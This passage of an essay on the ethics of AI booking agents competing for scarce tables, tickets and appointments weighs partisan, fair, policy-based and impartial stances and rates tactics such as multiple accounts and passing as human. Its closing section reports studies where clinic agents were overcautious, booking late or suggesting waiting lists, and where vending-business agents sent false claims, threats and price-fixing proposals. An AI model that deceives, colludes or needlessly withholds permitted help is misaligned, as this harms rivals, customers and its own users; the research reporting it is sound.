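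Heath relies heavily on a comparison with sport. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that people who risk harm voluntarily differ from people who have no choice. A runner chose to enter the race, and a diner can eat somewhere else. A patient who needs a clinic appointment never agreed to compete for one, so the comparison does much less to justify an agent taking the slot before that patient can.

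In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) is more sceptical about what people may do on someone else's behalf. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone manipulates and harms everyone else for personal gain. In another country, Roland, people have the same selfish aims, but each appoints someone else to pursue them. The same harms occur, yet the people of Roland are proud of serving their clients faithfully. Applbaum calls this the problem of hired hands, and argues that a promise to a client can't make it right to treat a third person in a way that would otherwise be wrong.

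An AI agent is a hired hand in this sense, so if its user may not book under a false name, the agent may not do it for her. Applbaum also separates what an institution may allow from what the people in it may do. The restaurant may sensibly accept bookings without investigating each one, but that doesn't show that a diner may book three evenings. He asks for reasons that the people who lose could reasonably accept. "We both tried under the same rule and I was first" is a fairly good reason to give a disappointed diner, while "I took three tables because I hadn't decided" is a much weaker one.

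### The partisan agent

The first argument for a partisan agent is that its user needs to trust it. A client can speak freely to a lawyer because the lawyer won't use what she says to help the other side. A user who suspected her agent of sometimes letting strangers go first would have to check its work, and might switch to another company's agent. The agent also knows very little about those strangers. On this view, legislators and sellers should protect rivals by making good rules, and the agent should do its best for its user within them.

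Applbaum is wary of such divisions of moral labour. He thinks their defenders must explain how one-sided effort leads to a good result overall, and show that the necessary conditions hold. In a courtroom, each side can have a lawyer, and a judge hears both. But in a noon drop, the user's rival may have no agent, and the website only checks whose request came first. There is little reason to expect a fair result just because every agent tries as hard as it can.

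Even lawyers' claims to a special role are controversial. An article in the legal journal Jotwell describes a first generation of legal ethicists who mostly agreed with Applbaum. They thought that lawyers must justify their actions in ordinary moral terms, whatever their profession's rules allowed. Later scholars put more weight on the lawyer's place in a legitimate legal system. But that defence would do little to justify a booking agent's actions, because a restaurant's website is not a court and its rules have no democratic authority.

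A defender of the partisan agent could reply that Applbaum is mainly concerned with much worse conduct, such as deception, coercion and violence. An honest, lawful agent does none of this, and a lost dinner reservation is a fairly small harm. This reply works well for ordinary shopping, where the agent rarely takes anything from another customer, but less well for scarce slots, because the law leaves so much of the competition for them unregulated. For example, the American ban on circumventing ticket controls doesn't cover restaurant tables, and a partisan agent could book all three evenings in its user's real name without breaking any law.

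### The fair competitor

A fair competitor would book only one evening. A restaurant takes reservations to fill its tables with diners, and it can't do that if people reserve tables they don't intend to use. The agent doesn't have to care about the restaurant or the other diners as much as it cares about its user. Heath says competitors don't have to aim at the wider purpose of a competition, but their actions must be consistent with it.

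This matters because rules can't cover everything. Heath gives the example of asthma inhalers, which some athletes without asthma use to improve their performance. The authorities don't ban inhalers because they can't easily tell who needs one, but their use by athletes without asthma is clearly against the spirit of the doping rules. Similarly, a restaurant allows cancellations because plans change, and it can't easily tell a diner who has fallen ill from one whose agent planned to cancel from the start.

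Sellers rarely explain what their rules are for. A restaurant might release tables at noon to reward its keenest customers, and an agent that can wait indefinitely partly defeats that purpose. It might only want an easy way to fill the room, in which case agents do no harm. Or it may release tables at noon because its booking platform offered no other option. An agent that decides for itself what a rule is for could easily settle on the purpose that suits its user.

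Often the agent doesn't need to know the restaurant's exact purpose. Booking three evenings to use one would defeat almost any purpose a restaurant could have. When plausible purposes conflict, the agent can ask the restaurant, or do what a considerate person would do when booking by hand. But that comparison gives little guidance on things nobody could do by hand, such as watching a page for cancellations day and night for a month.

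### The agent as a policy

A friend who books a table for you makes one decision about one evening. If a developer trains a model to book three evenings for an undecided user, that tendency works like a policy, because the model may do the same for every undecided user.

Suppose a restaurant has 100 tables on each of three evenings, and 300 parties each want dinner on any one evening. If each party's agent books one table, every party gets in. If each agent books a table on all three evenings, the first 100 parties fill the restaurant and the other 200 find nothing until cancellations begin. This happens even if no agent is faster or more dishonest than the others.

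A policy agent would reject triple booking because it couldn't accept everyone doing it. The agent can use the same test where the seller has no rule. For example, it wouldn't check for cancellations every second, because nobody gains an advantage once every agent does it.

Heath warns that such tests can go wrong in contests. A football player about to score the winning goal shouldn't stop to ask how he would like it if the other team did the same. We can easily avoid this problem by testing the general policy instead of the single act. Both teams can accept a policy of trying to win within the rules, even though neither wants to lose.

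His petrol stations are a harder case. If their owners asked whether they could all accept a price war, they would probably agree to keep prices high, and drivers would pay more. Agents could similarly agree not to bid against each other in an auction. Their users would save money at the seller's expense, and the low price would make the seats look less scarce than they were. The test therefore has to consider everyone the policy affects, including sellers and people without agents. Restraint in a noon drop passes this wider test fairly easily, because it reduces the seller's traffic and leaves more tables for people booking by hand.

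The test doesn't always give one answer. People might accept every agent checking once a minute, once an hour or not at all, and each policy would favour different users. An agent may also have to compete with others that have rejected the policy.

Even a company that cares only about its own users has some reason to consider their rivals, because some of those rivals may also be its users. Suppose it serves 30 per cent of the people competing for a restaurant's tables. If its agent uses a trick to get one user a table, there is about a 30 per cent chance that another of its users would otherwise have had it. If the company served everyone, such tricks would gain its users nothing as a group, and they would still pay for the agents' extra work. The larger the company's share of the people competing, the less these tricks help its users as a group.

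### The impartial agent

The argument for impartiality is most persuasive in medicine. Suppose a cancellation opens up a doctor's appointment this afternoon. The user wants a routine check that could wait a month, and another patient has worrying symptoms. A decent user who knew this would let the other patient go first. It seems wrong for her to get the appointment just because her agent can ignore what she would care about.

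Giving up an appointment doesn't ensure that it goes to the patient who needs it most. Suppose 30 other people are watching for a cancellation and three of them have urgent problems. The appointment goes to whoever has the fastest agent, and if all the agents are equally fast, the chance that an urgent patient gets it is only one in ten. The user's agent can't examine the other patients, and asking their agents would encourage all of them to exaggerate.

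The clinic can compare patients much better than an agent can, and an honest agent can help by describing the user's symptoms accurately and leaving urgent appointments to people who need them. If the user seems unaware that others may need the slot more, the agent can tell her and let her decide. She keeps control of her own appointment, and the clinic doesn't have to judge between emotional appeals from dozens of agents.

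This is also what a fair competitor would do if the clinic gave priority to need. The agent may favor its user, as long as it doesn't undermine a seller who is trying to be impartial. A partisan agent gives too little weight to the people it beats, and an impartial one would need to know far more about them than it can. Fair competition therefore seems the best general approach, with the policy test as a guide to cases that the seller's rules leave open.

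### One provider, two diners

Competing fairly is more complicated when two users of the same company's agent want the last table on Friday. A human concierge with two such clients would notice the conflict, but an AI company may not, because a separate copy of its model works for each user. One user might get the table only because her request went through a less busy server.

Lawyers generally can't represent both sides of a dispute, but they can often serve business rivals. In *Maling v. Finnegan* (2015), the highest court in Massachusetts decided that seeking patents on screwless eyeglasses for two competitors did not alone give a law firm a conflict of interest, since the clients wanted different patents for similar devices. Two diners who want the same table are more like two clients who want the same patent. But a law firm can send one client to another firm, and an AI company could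 hardly do this whenever two of its users want the same table.

A more practical answer is to choose a rule in advance and tell users what it is. The simplest rule would be first come, first served. This is easy to understand, but people would compete to be first on the company's app instead of the restaurant's website. They would ask for tables months ahead, including for evenings when they might not want to go out. If the company instead favoured whoever had the better reason, users would soon invent reasons, such as anniversaries.

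The company could also put subscribers on its most expensive plan first, but it would then be selling a better chance at reservations that the restaurant chose to offer for free. It should at least tell users on cheaper plans that others go ahead of them.

A random draw among the users who have asked for the same table avoids these problems, because nobody gains by asking early, exaggerating or paying more. It could also reduce traffic to the restaurant's booking platform. If a thousand users were watching one restaurant, the company could check the page once a minute for all of them, instead of a thousand times. When a table opened, the company would draw a name and book the table for that user.

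Such a system would give the company a lot of influence over who eats at popular restaurants. It would also change the restaurant's first-come, first-served rule for many diners. The company should therefore get the restaurant's agreement before running one.

When one company runs both users' agents, it can sometimes satisfy both users. Suppose one diner can come on Friday or Saturday, the other only on Friday, and the restaurant has one table left each evening. If both agents try for Friday and are equally quick, half the time the flexible diner gets the table and the other gets nothing. If the company books the flexible diner for Saturday instead, both get a table.

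This is easy to justify if the flexible diner doesn't care which evening he gets. If he slightly prefers Friday, the company would be putting another customer's interests ahead of his, and should do so only under a rule he has accepted. Many users would probably accept one, since next time they may be the person who can only come on Friday. The company also has to keep each customer's plans private. It can offer him Saturday without saying who is dining on Friday.

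### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published principles offer some support for fair competition but leave much of the detail to the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind report, describes good behaviour as a balance between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by favouring one party too much at another's expense, for example by harming the public to please its user or by steering its user towards the developer's business partners. A diner who misses out on a table belongs to society in this scheme, but the scheme doesn't specify how much advantage over that diner is too much.

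OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec's five main values. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Acting with care includes paying attention to "the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social norms.

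OpenAI's general values extend to people other than the user, including other diners, and taking turns is a familiar social norm. But the agent can't always treat another diner's loss of a table as a harm to avoid, or it could never book a scarce one. The values don't make clear where acceptable competition ends.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it. Thousands of unnecessary requests to a restaurant's website are a side effect of looking for a table, so a user may now have more say over whether the model avoids them. OpenAI's higher-level limits still apply, including those on breaking the law. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he also reported an AI model's assessment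 that it would make no practical difference.

The new Spec also discusses following the letter and the spirit of instructions. Mowshowitz reports a note against getting around restrictions by delegating the work to others, so an agent that may not do something itself shouldn't ask another program to do it. It is less clear whether a website's terms count as such a restriction. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An agent that has found three free tables for an undecided user could be a useful example to add.

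OpenAI leaves some of the responsibility with users. According to its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations." A user who tells an agent to cheat can't excuse it by saying that OpenAI's rules didn't cover it.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, and the company treats it as the final authority on them. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This is close to fair competition. Anthropic also suggests asking what policies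 Claude would want other agents in its position to follow, which is close to the policy test.

The negotiation example doesn't settle what an agent should do in a drop, because a negotiator can usually see who is on the other side, and that person can refuse the deal. An agent booking a table can't see its user's rivals, and they have no chance to object. Anthropic also expects Claude to consider relevant policies, but a restaurant that lets agents book may have no rule on how many evenings one diner can hold. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, so the document is better evidence of what the company intends than of what its agents do.

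### Does restraint just help the bots?

Scalpers are unlikely to adopt any of these principles. If a fan's agent refuses to use false names, a reseller's bot may get the ticket instead, and the fan may then have to pay the reseller several times the original price.

Applbaum discusses two forms of this argument. The first is that if one person doesn't do something wrong, someone else will. The second is that someone else will do something even worse. He thinks the first may be true but justifies little. The second would justify a great deal, but he doesn't think it holds for the professions he examines. He does allow that people might reasonably accept an exception to a moral rule if following it would defeat the rule's purpose.

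For ticket sales, the argument depends on who would otherwise get the ticket. Suppose resellers would take 60 per cent of the tickets that honest agents leave and other fans would take 40 per cent. A fan who lost out to an agent using a false name could reasonably object, because she hadn't cheated. One such purchase has a tiny effect on other fans, but a developer whose agents made 50,000 of them would take about 20,000 tickets from those fans, and couldn't say that its choice made no difference.

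Heath thinks a rival's cheating may sometimes excuse cheating in response, but never justifies it. An athlete who takes steroids because everyone else does has still done wrong, though people may blame him less. The excuse should be stronger when a person has more to lose. A diner who uses a false name to get a fashionable table has almost no excuse. When resellers were taking nearly every visa appointment at the German consulate in Beirut, a Syrian refugee who used software to get one had a strong excuse, even though another refugee may have gone without. A company that sold such software to everyone would have a much weaker excuse, because it could press the consulate for a fairer system instead.

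An agent can show restraint and still compete. It can be ready when a sale opens, fill in the form correctly and respond as soon as its turn comes, without breaking a rule or defeating the rule's purpose. It will probably still lose some tickets to scalpers, but its developer will have a better chance of making agreements with companies like OpenTable and Resy, which admit assistants through connections they control. A developer known for evading rules could lose those connections, and its users would then find it harder to book thousands of ordinary restaurants.

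### When a ban serves the seller

Some restrictions on agents protect other customers, and some mainly protect the seller. If a shop bans agents but has plenty of kettles, an agent that buys one anyway doesn't harm any rival. So an agent's duties to rivals can't explain why it should obey every ban.

The agent has other reasons to obey the seller's rules. The user has usually agreed to the seller's terms, and she may lose her booking or account if the agent breaks them. The agent is also a poor judge of the seller's motives, because almost any rule can look selfish to someone who wants to get around it. Many rules benefit both the seller and its customers. A restaurant that limits each diner to one booking treats its customers more fairly and has fewer empty tables.

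Applbaum's discussion of government officials is helpful for thinking about agents. He rejects both the obedient servant who never questions an order and the official who does whatever he can get away with. He wants people who disobey to consider whether an authority is acting within its powers and for legitimate reasons. A restaurant has fairly broad authority to decide how people book its tables. A government office that offers residence permits only through a website has much less reason to refuse help to an applicant who can't use the site because of a disability, since she can't get her permit anywhere else.

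An agent that meets a ban can usually tell the user about it, do whatever the seller still allows, and leave the booking to her. If the developer thinks the ban is unfair, it can negotiate with the seller, challenge the ban in court or ask legislators to change the law. It can do all of this openly, without designing its agents to pass as human.

Developers should also accept fairer rules when sellers offer them. Heath adds that companies shouldn't oppose rule changes meant to correct a market failure, a principle with no exact equivalent in sport. A restaurant that replaced its noon race with a lottery would remove much of the waste and let people take part with or without an agent. A developer that sells fast agents would lose some business, but if it opposed the lottery as well as the ban, it would be hard to believe that fairness was its main concern.

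## Which tactics are acceptable for an agent?

An agent that finds a restaurant full has to decide whether to keep reloading the page, try a second account or give up. A general duty to compete fairly does little to settle which of these is acceptable, and regulators have concentrated on other problems. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority expects providers of personal agents to explain their products' limits and let customers control how much an agent does on its own, according to Business Quarter. These measures protect the agent's user but not other diners who want the same table.

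Six questions can help an agent judge a tactic:

1. Does the seller permit it? Permission can come from the posted terms, from a connection that the seller provides for agents, or from a member of staff. If the seller has no rule, the agent can do what customers ordinarily do.
2. Is it honest? The agent shouldn't give a false name, a false reason or a false impression of who is asking.
3. Does it keep to one claim per person? Someone who wants one dinner should take one table, counting every account and every restaurant.
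4. Does the user intend to use what the agent takes?
5. Is the load on the site proportionate? Page requests, phone calls and staff time all count.
6. Would the allocation still work if every agent did it?

A tactic that involves lying is unacceptable, even if it passes every other test. The seller's consent can make up for most other failures, as when a restaurant agrees to keep two evenings free while a couple choose a wedding date. If the only problem is the load the agent creates, it may just need to do less. A tactic that passes all six tests is acceptable even though someone else may miss out because of it.

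### Codes that draw similar lines

Hotel concierges were getting guests into full restaurants long before AI agents. *The secret world of hotel concierges* (Craig, 2026) describes Les Clefs d'Or, an association of 4,000 concierges who will help with almost any request unless it is "illegal, unethical or immoral". Les Clefs d'Or Australia's *Code of Ethics* requires members to obey the law and honour every commitment they make. It also counts suppliers among the people a concierge serves, so booking three tables to use one would be hard to reconcile with the code.

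The Australian code has no rule about the people who lose a table to a concierge's guest. Concierges also depend heavily on personal connections. Bloomberg gives their first two rules as "Never say no" and "Always maintain your contacts". But a maître d' can refuse a concierge's request, and the concierge can ask for only so many favours a night. An AI company with millions of users could make far more requests, many of them to websites where no person decides whether to grant each one.

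Web crawlers, the programs that search engines use to read websites, follow rules about permission and load. A site's owner can list the pages that crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt. *RFC 9309* sets out the standard, which Martijn Koster first defined in 1994. *The case for the robots exclusion protocol* reports that more than 4 billion hosts use robots.txt or related controls, and that most crawler operators obey them. But the file can't block crawlers that ignore it. In a 2022 message in the IETF's mail archive, one of the standard's editors called it "just wrong" to suggest that robots.txt is a valid security measure.

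*Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kühlewind and Kohn, 2026) proposed fuller rules, including identifying the crawler clearly and not interfering with a site's regular operation. The draft, posted on the IETF's website, expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard. Martin Splitt of Google gives similar advice in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On Good Web Crawler Attributes*, including slowing down when the server does. An agent that opens one booking page for its user isn't obviously a crawler, but if it reloads that page all night, it should follow the same rules.

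Sports deal more directly with rivals. A football referee can show a yellow card to a player who fakes an injury, which is similar to an agent faking a bereavement. Loopholes are harder to handle. In a one-day cricket match in 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. Australia's captain told the bowler to roll the ball along the ground, which made a six practically impossible. The rules allowed this, but many people thought it disgraceful, and cricket's authorities soon banned it. An agent that books three evenings to use one exploits a similar loophole, but a booking site has no referee to judge it.

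### Twelve tactics

The table applies the six tests to twelve tactics, starting with the most acceptable. The last column gives the verdicts of the partisan agent, fair competitor, policy agent and impartial agent.

| Tactic | Verdict | Tests it may fail | Positions that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an alert | Yes | None | All four |
| Preparing the form in advance | Yes | None | All four |
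| One attempt at release | Yes | None | All four, unless a rival's need is greater |
| Joining a waiting list | Yes | None | All four |
| Taking turns with other agents | Yes, if it only means holding back | Permission, one claim | All but the partisan, unless its user gains |
| Constant polling | Only at a modest rate | Load, every agent | Partisan |
| Holding several tables | Only if the seller agrees | One claim, intended use, every agent | Partisan |
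| Buying to resell | Only if the seller agrees | Permission, intended use | Partisan, where lawful |
| Several accounts | No | Permission, honesty, one claim | Partisan, if the names are real |
| Getting past an access control | No | Permission, often honesty | Partisan, if lawful and honest |
| Passing as human on the phone | No | Honesty | None |
| Inventing an illness or bereavement | No | Honesty | None |

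The four positions largely agree on the tactics at the top and bottom of this table. In the middle, the partisan agent is usually the only one that would use the tactic, because it rules out only what is illegal or dishonest. The other three can still disagree with one another. If a restaurant said it didn't mind being checked every second, a fair competitor could check that often, but a policy agent would see no point in it, because no one would gain if every agent did the same. An impartial agent might give up even a slot it got from an alert if it knew that someone else needed it more.

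### Ordinary preparation

**Alerts** create very little traffic, because the seller sends a message when a table opens and nobody has to keep checking. Columbia News Service mentions the "Notify" alerts that New Yorkers set on Resy. An agent may respond to an alert immediately, although other people will probably have received it too.

Preparing the form gives an agent an advantage over someone typing an address on a phone, but people can save their details in advance too. The agent should agree with its user on the party size, the acceptable times and any cancellation fee before the sale opens, so that it doesn't book a table without knowing whether the user wants it.

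**One attempt at release** should mean trying for one booking, even if this takes more than one click. Barmann got an error each time he tried to book at Julius' Castle, and anyone would have tried again. An agent can also retry at a reasonable pace, but it shouldn't send 50 requests at once to raise the chance that one gets through.

**Joining a waiting list** is fine as long as the agent gives the user's real name, lists only times she could come, and removes her when her plans change.

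### Taking turns

Suppose ten people each want the same table every week, and nobody else does. If their equally fast agents race for it, each person has a 10 per cent chance of getting it each week. If the agents take turns, each person gets it once every ten weeks, which matches the average from racing, and only one agent has to try each week.

The rota works much less well when people outside it also want the table. If the ten members and ten outsiders all raced, each would have a 5 per cent chance every week. Under the rota, a member would have a 1 in 11 chance once every ten weeks, which averages less than 1 per cent a week. The members' ten agents might then all try to book for whichever member's turn it was, which would break the rule of one claim per person.

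Agents may therefore agree to hold back if their users accept a lower chance of getting a slot, but they shouldn't agree to combine their entries. They also shouldn't agree to take turns winning auctions, which could be illegal bid-rigging.

### How often may an agent check?

Constant polling is hard to judge because a single request is harmless and sellers often don't publish a limit. Suppose again that a thousand requests cost the booking platform one cent. An agent that checks every ten minutes for a month costs the platform about four cents, while one that checks every second costs it about $26.

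If nobody else is looking, an agent that checks every ten minutes will find any table that stays open that long. Checking every second mainly helps the user beat other people to the table, and only until their agents do the same. Checking that often is therefore hard to justify unless the seller agrees to it.

However, checking at a modest rate can hurt the user's chances. An agent that checks every ten minutes has only about one chance in 1,200 of seeing a cancelled table before a rival that checks every second. A partisan agent would respond by checking more often, but a fair competitor should tell its user about the disadvantage, use the seller's alerts if there are any, and accept that it will sometimes lose.

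Checking every ten minutes is only a reasonable starting point, and once a minute might be fine for a large platform on the day of the dinner. The agent should follow any limit the seller gives, slow down when the site does, and stop when the user no longer wants the table. A seller could make this much easier by publishing a limit or offering alerts.

### Taking more than one needs

Restaurant Online's *No-show rates fall year-on-year, report finds* (2026) reports that British no-shows fell by 6 per cent in a year, and that 83 per cent of customers in OpenTable research recognised that failing to honour a reservation can hurt a restaurant. But someone who cancels two days ahead may not think of herself as a no-show, even though she has kept other people from booking the table until then.

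A limit of one claim per person is difficult to enforce across restaurants because each restaurant knows only about its own booking. YeahThatsKosher, a dining site for Jewish travellers, complains about people who book at several to "keep options open" and then fail to cancel. The agent knows about all of its user's bookings and can keep her to one. It can book the evening she is most likely to want and change the booking if she prefers another that is still free, so she keeps most of her flexibility.

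**Using several accounts** usually requires false details, and the user may have to give a false name on arrival. BNN Bloomberg (2023) described guests who seemed nervous when checking in at restaurants because they weren't using their real names. A manager at the New York bar Double Chicken Please said that invalid email addresses and a run of prime-time weekend bookings were signs of a bot. An ordinary user whose agent hoarded tables might show much the same signs.

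A couple who each try to book a table for the same dinner are a milder case. Both intend to come, and friends often do this for concert tickets. The couple has an advantage over someone dining alone, but neither person has used a false identity or claimed more than one table. Their agents may both try if the seller has no rule against it, and if both succeed, one should cancel immediately.

**Buying to resell** becomes more acceptable when the original seller takes part. Columbia News Service reports that Dorsia, a members' app, gets its tables directly from restaurants and requires diners to spend a minimum amount there. Stephen Zagor, a former restaurant owner, said he would be flattered if someone paid four times the price to eat at his restaurant, but furious if he hadn't authorised the sale and made nothing from it.

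Whether a purchase is acceptable depends on the user's plan when she buys. Someone who planned to attend but falls ill can sell her ticket if the seller and the law allow it. An agent can't be certain of its user's plan, but it can ask about it if, for example, she wants tickets to six concerts in different cities on the same night.

### False impressions and barriers

An agent may tell a restaurant about a real bereavement if its user wants it to, but shouldn't invent or exaggerate one.

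Some human resellers already misrepresent themselves on the phone. The student reseller Alex Eisler told the *New Yorker* that he sometimes used different accents because restaurants recognised his voice, according to Market Realist. An AI voice could do this much more easily. The caller at Bouchon Racine admitted to being an AI when Dave Strauss asked. An agent should at least do that, and should preferably say so at the start, because a busy host may not think to ask.

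This will sometimes lose the user a table, because the restaurant may hang up. If she can phone the restaurant herself, she can try again. If a disability prevents her from phoning, the agent can also explain that, with her permission, and ask how she can book.

**Getting past an access control** overrides the seller's clearest way of refusing permission. It may also break the law, particularly for tickets, but it fails the tests even where it is legal. If a human-verification test appears, the agent can let the user complete it herself, provided the site otherwise allows agents. It shouldn't rely on her answer to keep reloading the page for eight hours, because she is no longer there.

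### When a site bans every agent

Companies sometimes block agents unintentionally. Neely (2026), summarising an October report by The Verge, notes that some personal agents were setting off systems built to stop data scrapers and fraud. Other companies restricted agents deliberately. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab blocked them from customer accounts for security reasons, Delta was stopping them from booking tickets, and Yelp admitted only those that paid for its data licensing programme. When an agent can't tell whether a block is deliberate, it should check the terms or ask its user to take over.

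A ban on every agent is harder to judge than a queue or a purchase limit, because it stops even an agent that passes the other five tests. Meta responded to the blocks on its agent Muse by saying that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. This is a good reason for a restaurant to reconsider its ban, but it doesn't show that an agent may ignore the ban, because the customer can usually still book by hand.

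If every agent ignored bans and disguised itself, sites would probably add more human-verification tests, which people booking by hand would also have to pass. It therefore seems better for an agent booking a restaurant table to obey a ban, even one that mainly protects the seller's business. The case for obeying bans is weaker for a public service that people can reach only online, but even there the agent should ask openly for an exception.

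A partisan agent might try to book anyway, after warning its user that she could lose the table. But it must be honest and can't disguise itself, and a site can easily block an agent that identifies itself. So in practice, the four positions differ less on bans than they first seem to.

### "Do whatever it takes"

Suppose a user tells her agent to do whatever it takes to get a table for two on Friday at a restaurant that is already full. The agent should first ask what times she could manage, whether she would sit at the bar, and how large a deposit or cancellation fee she would accept. It shouldn't read her request as permission to spend without limit or lie for her.

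The agent then joins the restaurant's waiting list and sets an alert. If no alert is available and the site allows agents, the agent checks for cancellations every ten minutes until it is too late for her to get there. It also suggests that she phone, or offers to call once and say that it is an AI. A call may work better than the website. Faisal reports that Jeremy King said diners would find it much easier to get a prime table at his London restaurants by phone.

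A user waiting for a table at a full restaurant may want a backup booking. The agent can make one at a restaurant with plenty of free tables, since this is unlikely to keep anyone else out. If the first restaurant offers her a table, the agent cancels the backup. It should stop looking for a table at the first restaurant before it is too late for the second to fill a cancelled booking.

The agent declines to open an account in the name of the user's sister, claim that it is the user's last evening with a dying relative, or reload the booking page every second. It also declines to buy a reservation from a reseller the restaurant hasn't approved, particularly if the user would have to give someone else's name at the door.

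The agent tells its user that the restaurant is full, what it is doing to get a table, and that faster software may get a cancelled table first. It doesn't need to lecture her about every tactic it has ruled out. If she asks for one of them, it can explain in a sentence why it won't use it and offer something else. If she still has no table on Friday afternoon, it tells her early enough for her to make other plans.

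### The same request for a doctor

Suppose she needs a specialist's appointment that week and the clinic is full. The agent asks about her symptoms before looking for cancellations, because she may need urgent care that day. If she does, it directs her there at once instead of leaving her on a waiting list.

If she can safely wait a few days, her health justifies more effort than a dinner reservation would. The agent can call when the clinic opens, ask whether a nurse or doctor could see her sooner by video, and help her ask her own doctor for an urgent referral. It can also join several clinics' waiting lists if they allow this, because a place on a list doesn't yet take an appointment from anyone. Once a clinic offers her a suitable time, the agent removes her from the other lists.

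The other patients also have more to lose than other diners. An invented symptom is much worse than an invented anniversary because it could put her ahead of someone who really has that symptom. So the agent describes her condition accurately, including anything that makes it less urgent.

A partisan agent would take the first cancelled appointment it found, even if its user only wanted a routine check. A fair competitor would first ask whether the clinic keeps cancelled appointments for urgent patients and, if so, book the next routine appointment instead.

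## How do current AI agents behave when they compete?

AI agents already book tables and buy tickets, but there seems to be no published experiment in which several of them compete for the same slots. Two recent studies each test part of this situation. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) simulates a limited product release in which ten shopping agents compete for ten pairs of headphones, but it generates the agents' preferences with a formula and uses no AI model. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) has agents reserve tables and book flights, with instructions to stay within a budget and share no more personal information than necessary. Each test has one user, one agent and one platform, so the agent has no competition for the booking.

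The best evidence therefore comes from contests over other things, such as clinic appointments, computing time and stock for vending machines. These experiments help show whether agents lie or break rules, whether they harm rivals without breaking any rule, and whether the whole group ends up worse off. These questions need separate answers because the group's total can fall when an agent politely gives up and leaves a slot empty, and can rise when an agent pushes a rival aside.

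### A clinic with a full calendar

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to a booking contest by simulating a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients contact the clinic over a morning, each with a deadline, and the clinic can see them in time only by moving a routine patient to another slot. In one version, a single AI agent, the coordinator, handles every caller. In the other, each caller has a separate agent that can change the calendar and message the other agents. A case counts as a success if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the routine patient gets a new one.

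The table shows success rates when patients gave all the important facts in one call, and when the facts arrived over several calls:

| Model | One call, coordinator | One call, separate agents | Several calls, coordinator | Several calls, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
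| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Separate agents did worse with every model, though sometimes only slightly. This was partly because a fact that made a patient's case urgent could reach somebody else's agent, such as a relative's. But in 57 per cent of the several-call cases that Opus 5's agents missed, the patient's own agent had all the facts and still didn't book in time.

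The Claude agents failed mostly because they were too cautious. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above what their coordinators had achieved. Much of the gap therefore came from the agents' instructions and was not an inevitable result of giving each patient a separate agent.

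In this clinic, moving a stranger's appointment was the right thing to do, but a real patient's agent couldn't do it. The agents' reluctance may also depend on seeing whose appointment they would have to move. When a restaurant releases its tables at noon, nobody has one yet and the agent can't see who misses out, so the same model might compete much harder.

### Do competing agents lie?

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs. Typically, four agents share a location and its customers for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and tries to make as much profit as it can. The agents can also trade with one another. Their instructions were to run a profitable business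 and included no rules about honesty.

Li and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the emails, and used the simulation's own records to check factual claims. They classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations. About 65 per cent of them made false claims, and about 21 per cent involved collusion. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Real businesses that agreed to this would be fixing prices, which is illegal in the United States and the European Union.

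The study found that agents sent misaligned emails more often when they were short of stock, with an *odds ratio* of 1.58. This means that the odds of an email being misaligned (the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't) were 1.58 times as high as when agents had plenty of stock. For example, if 12 per cent of an agent's emails were misaligned when it had plenty of stock, about 18 per cent would be misaligned when it was short. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows the statistical uncertainty, runs from 1.09 to 2.29, or between 13 and 24 per cent of emails in this example.

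This result depends partly on which model judges the emails. The ratio fell to 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and 1.31 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and both confidence intervals included 1 (no difference). When Li and colleagues counted only the emails that all three judges considered misaligned, the ratio was 1.10. The result remained statistically significant when they counted emails that a majority of the judges considered misaligned. The connection between scarcity and dishonesty is therefore plausible but far from certain. Even if it is real, the reason may be that agents with little stock have more to keep track of and make more mistakes.

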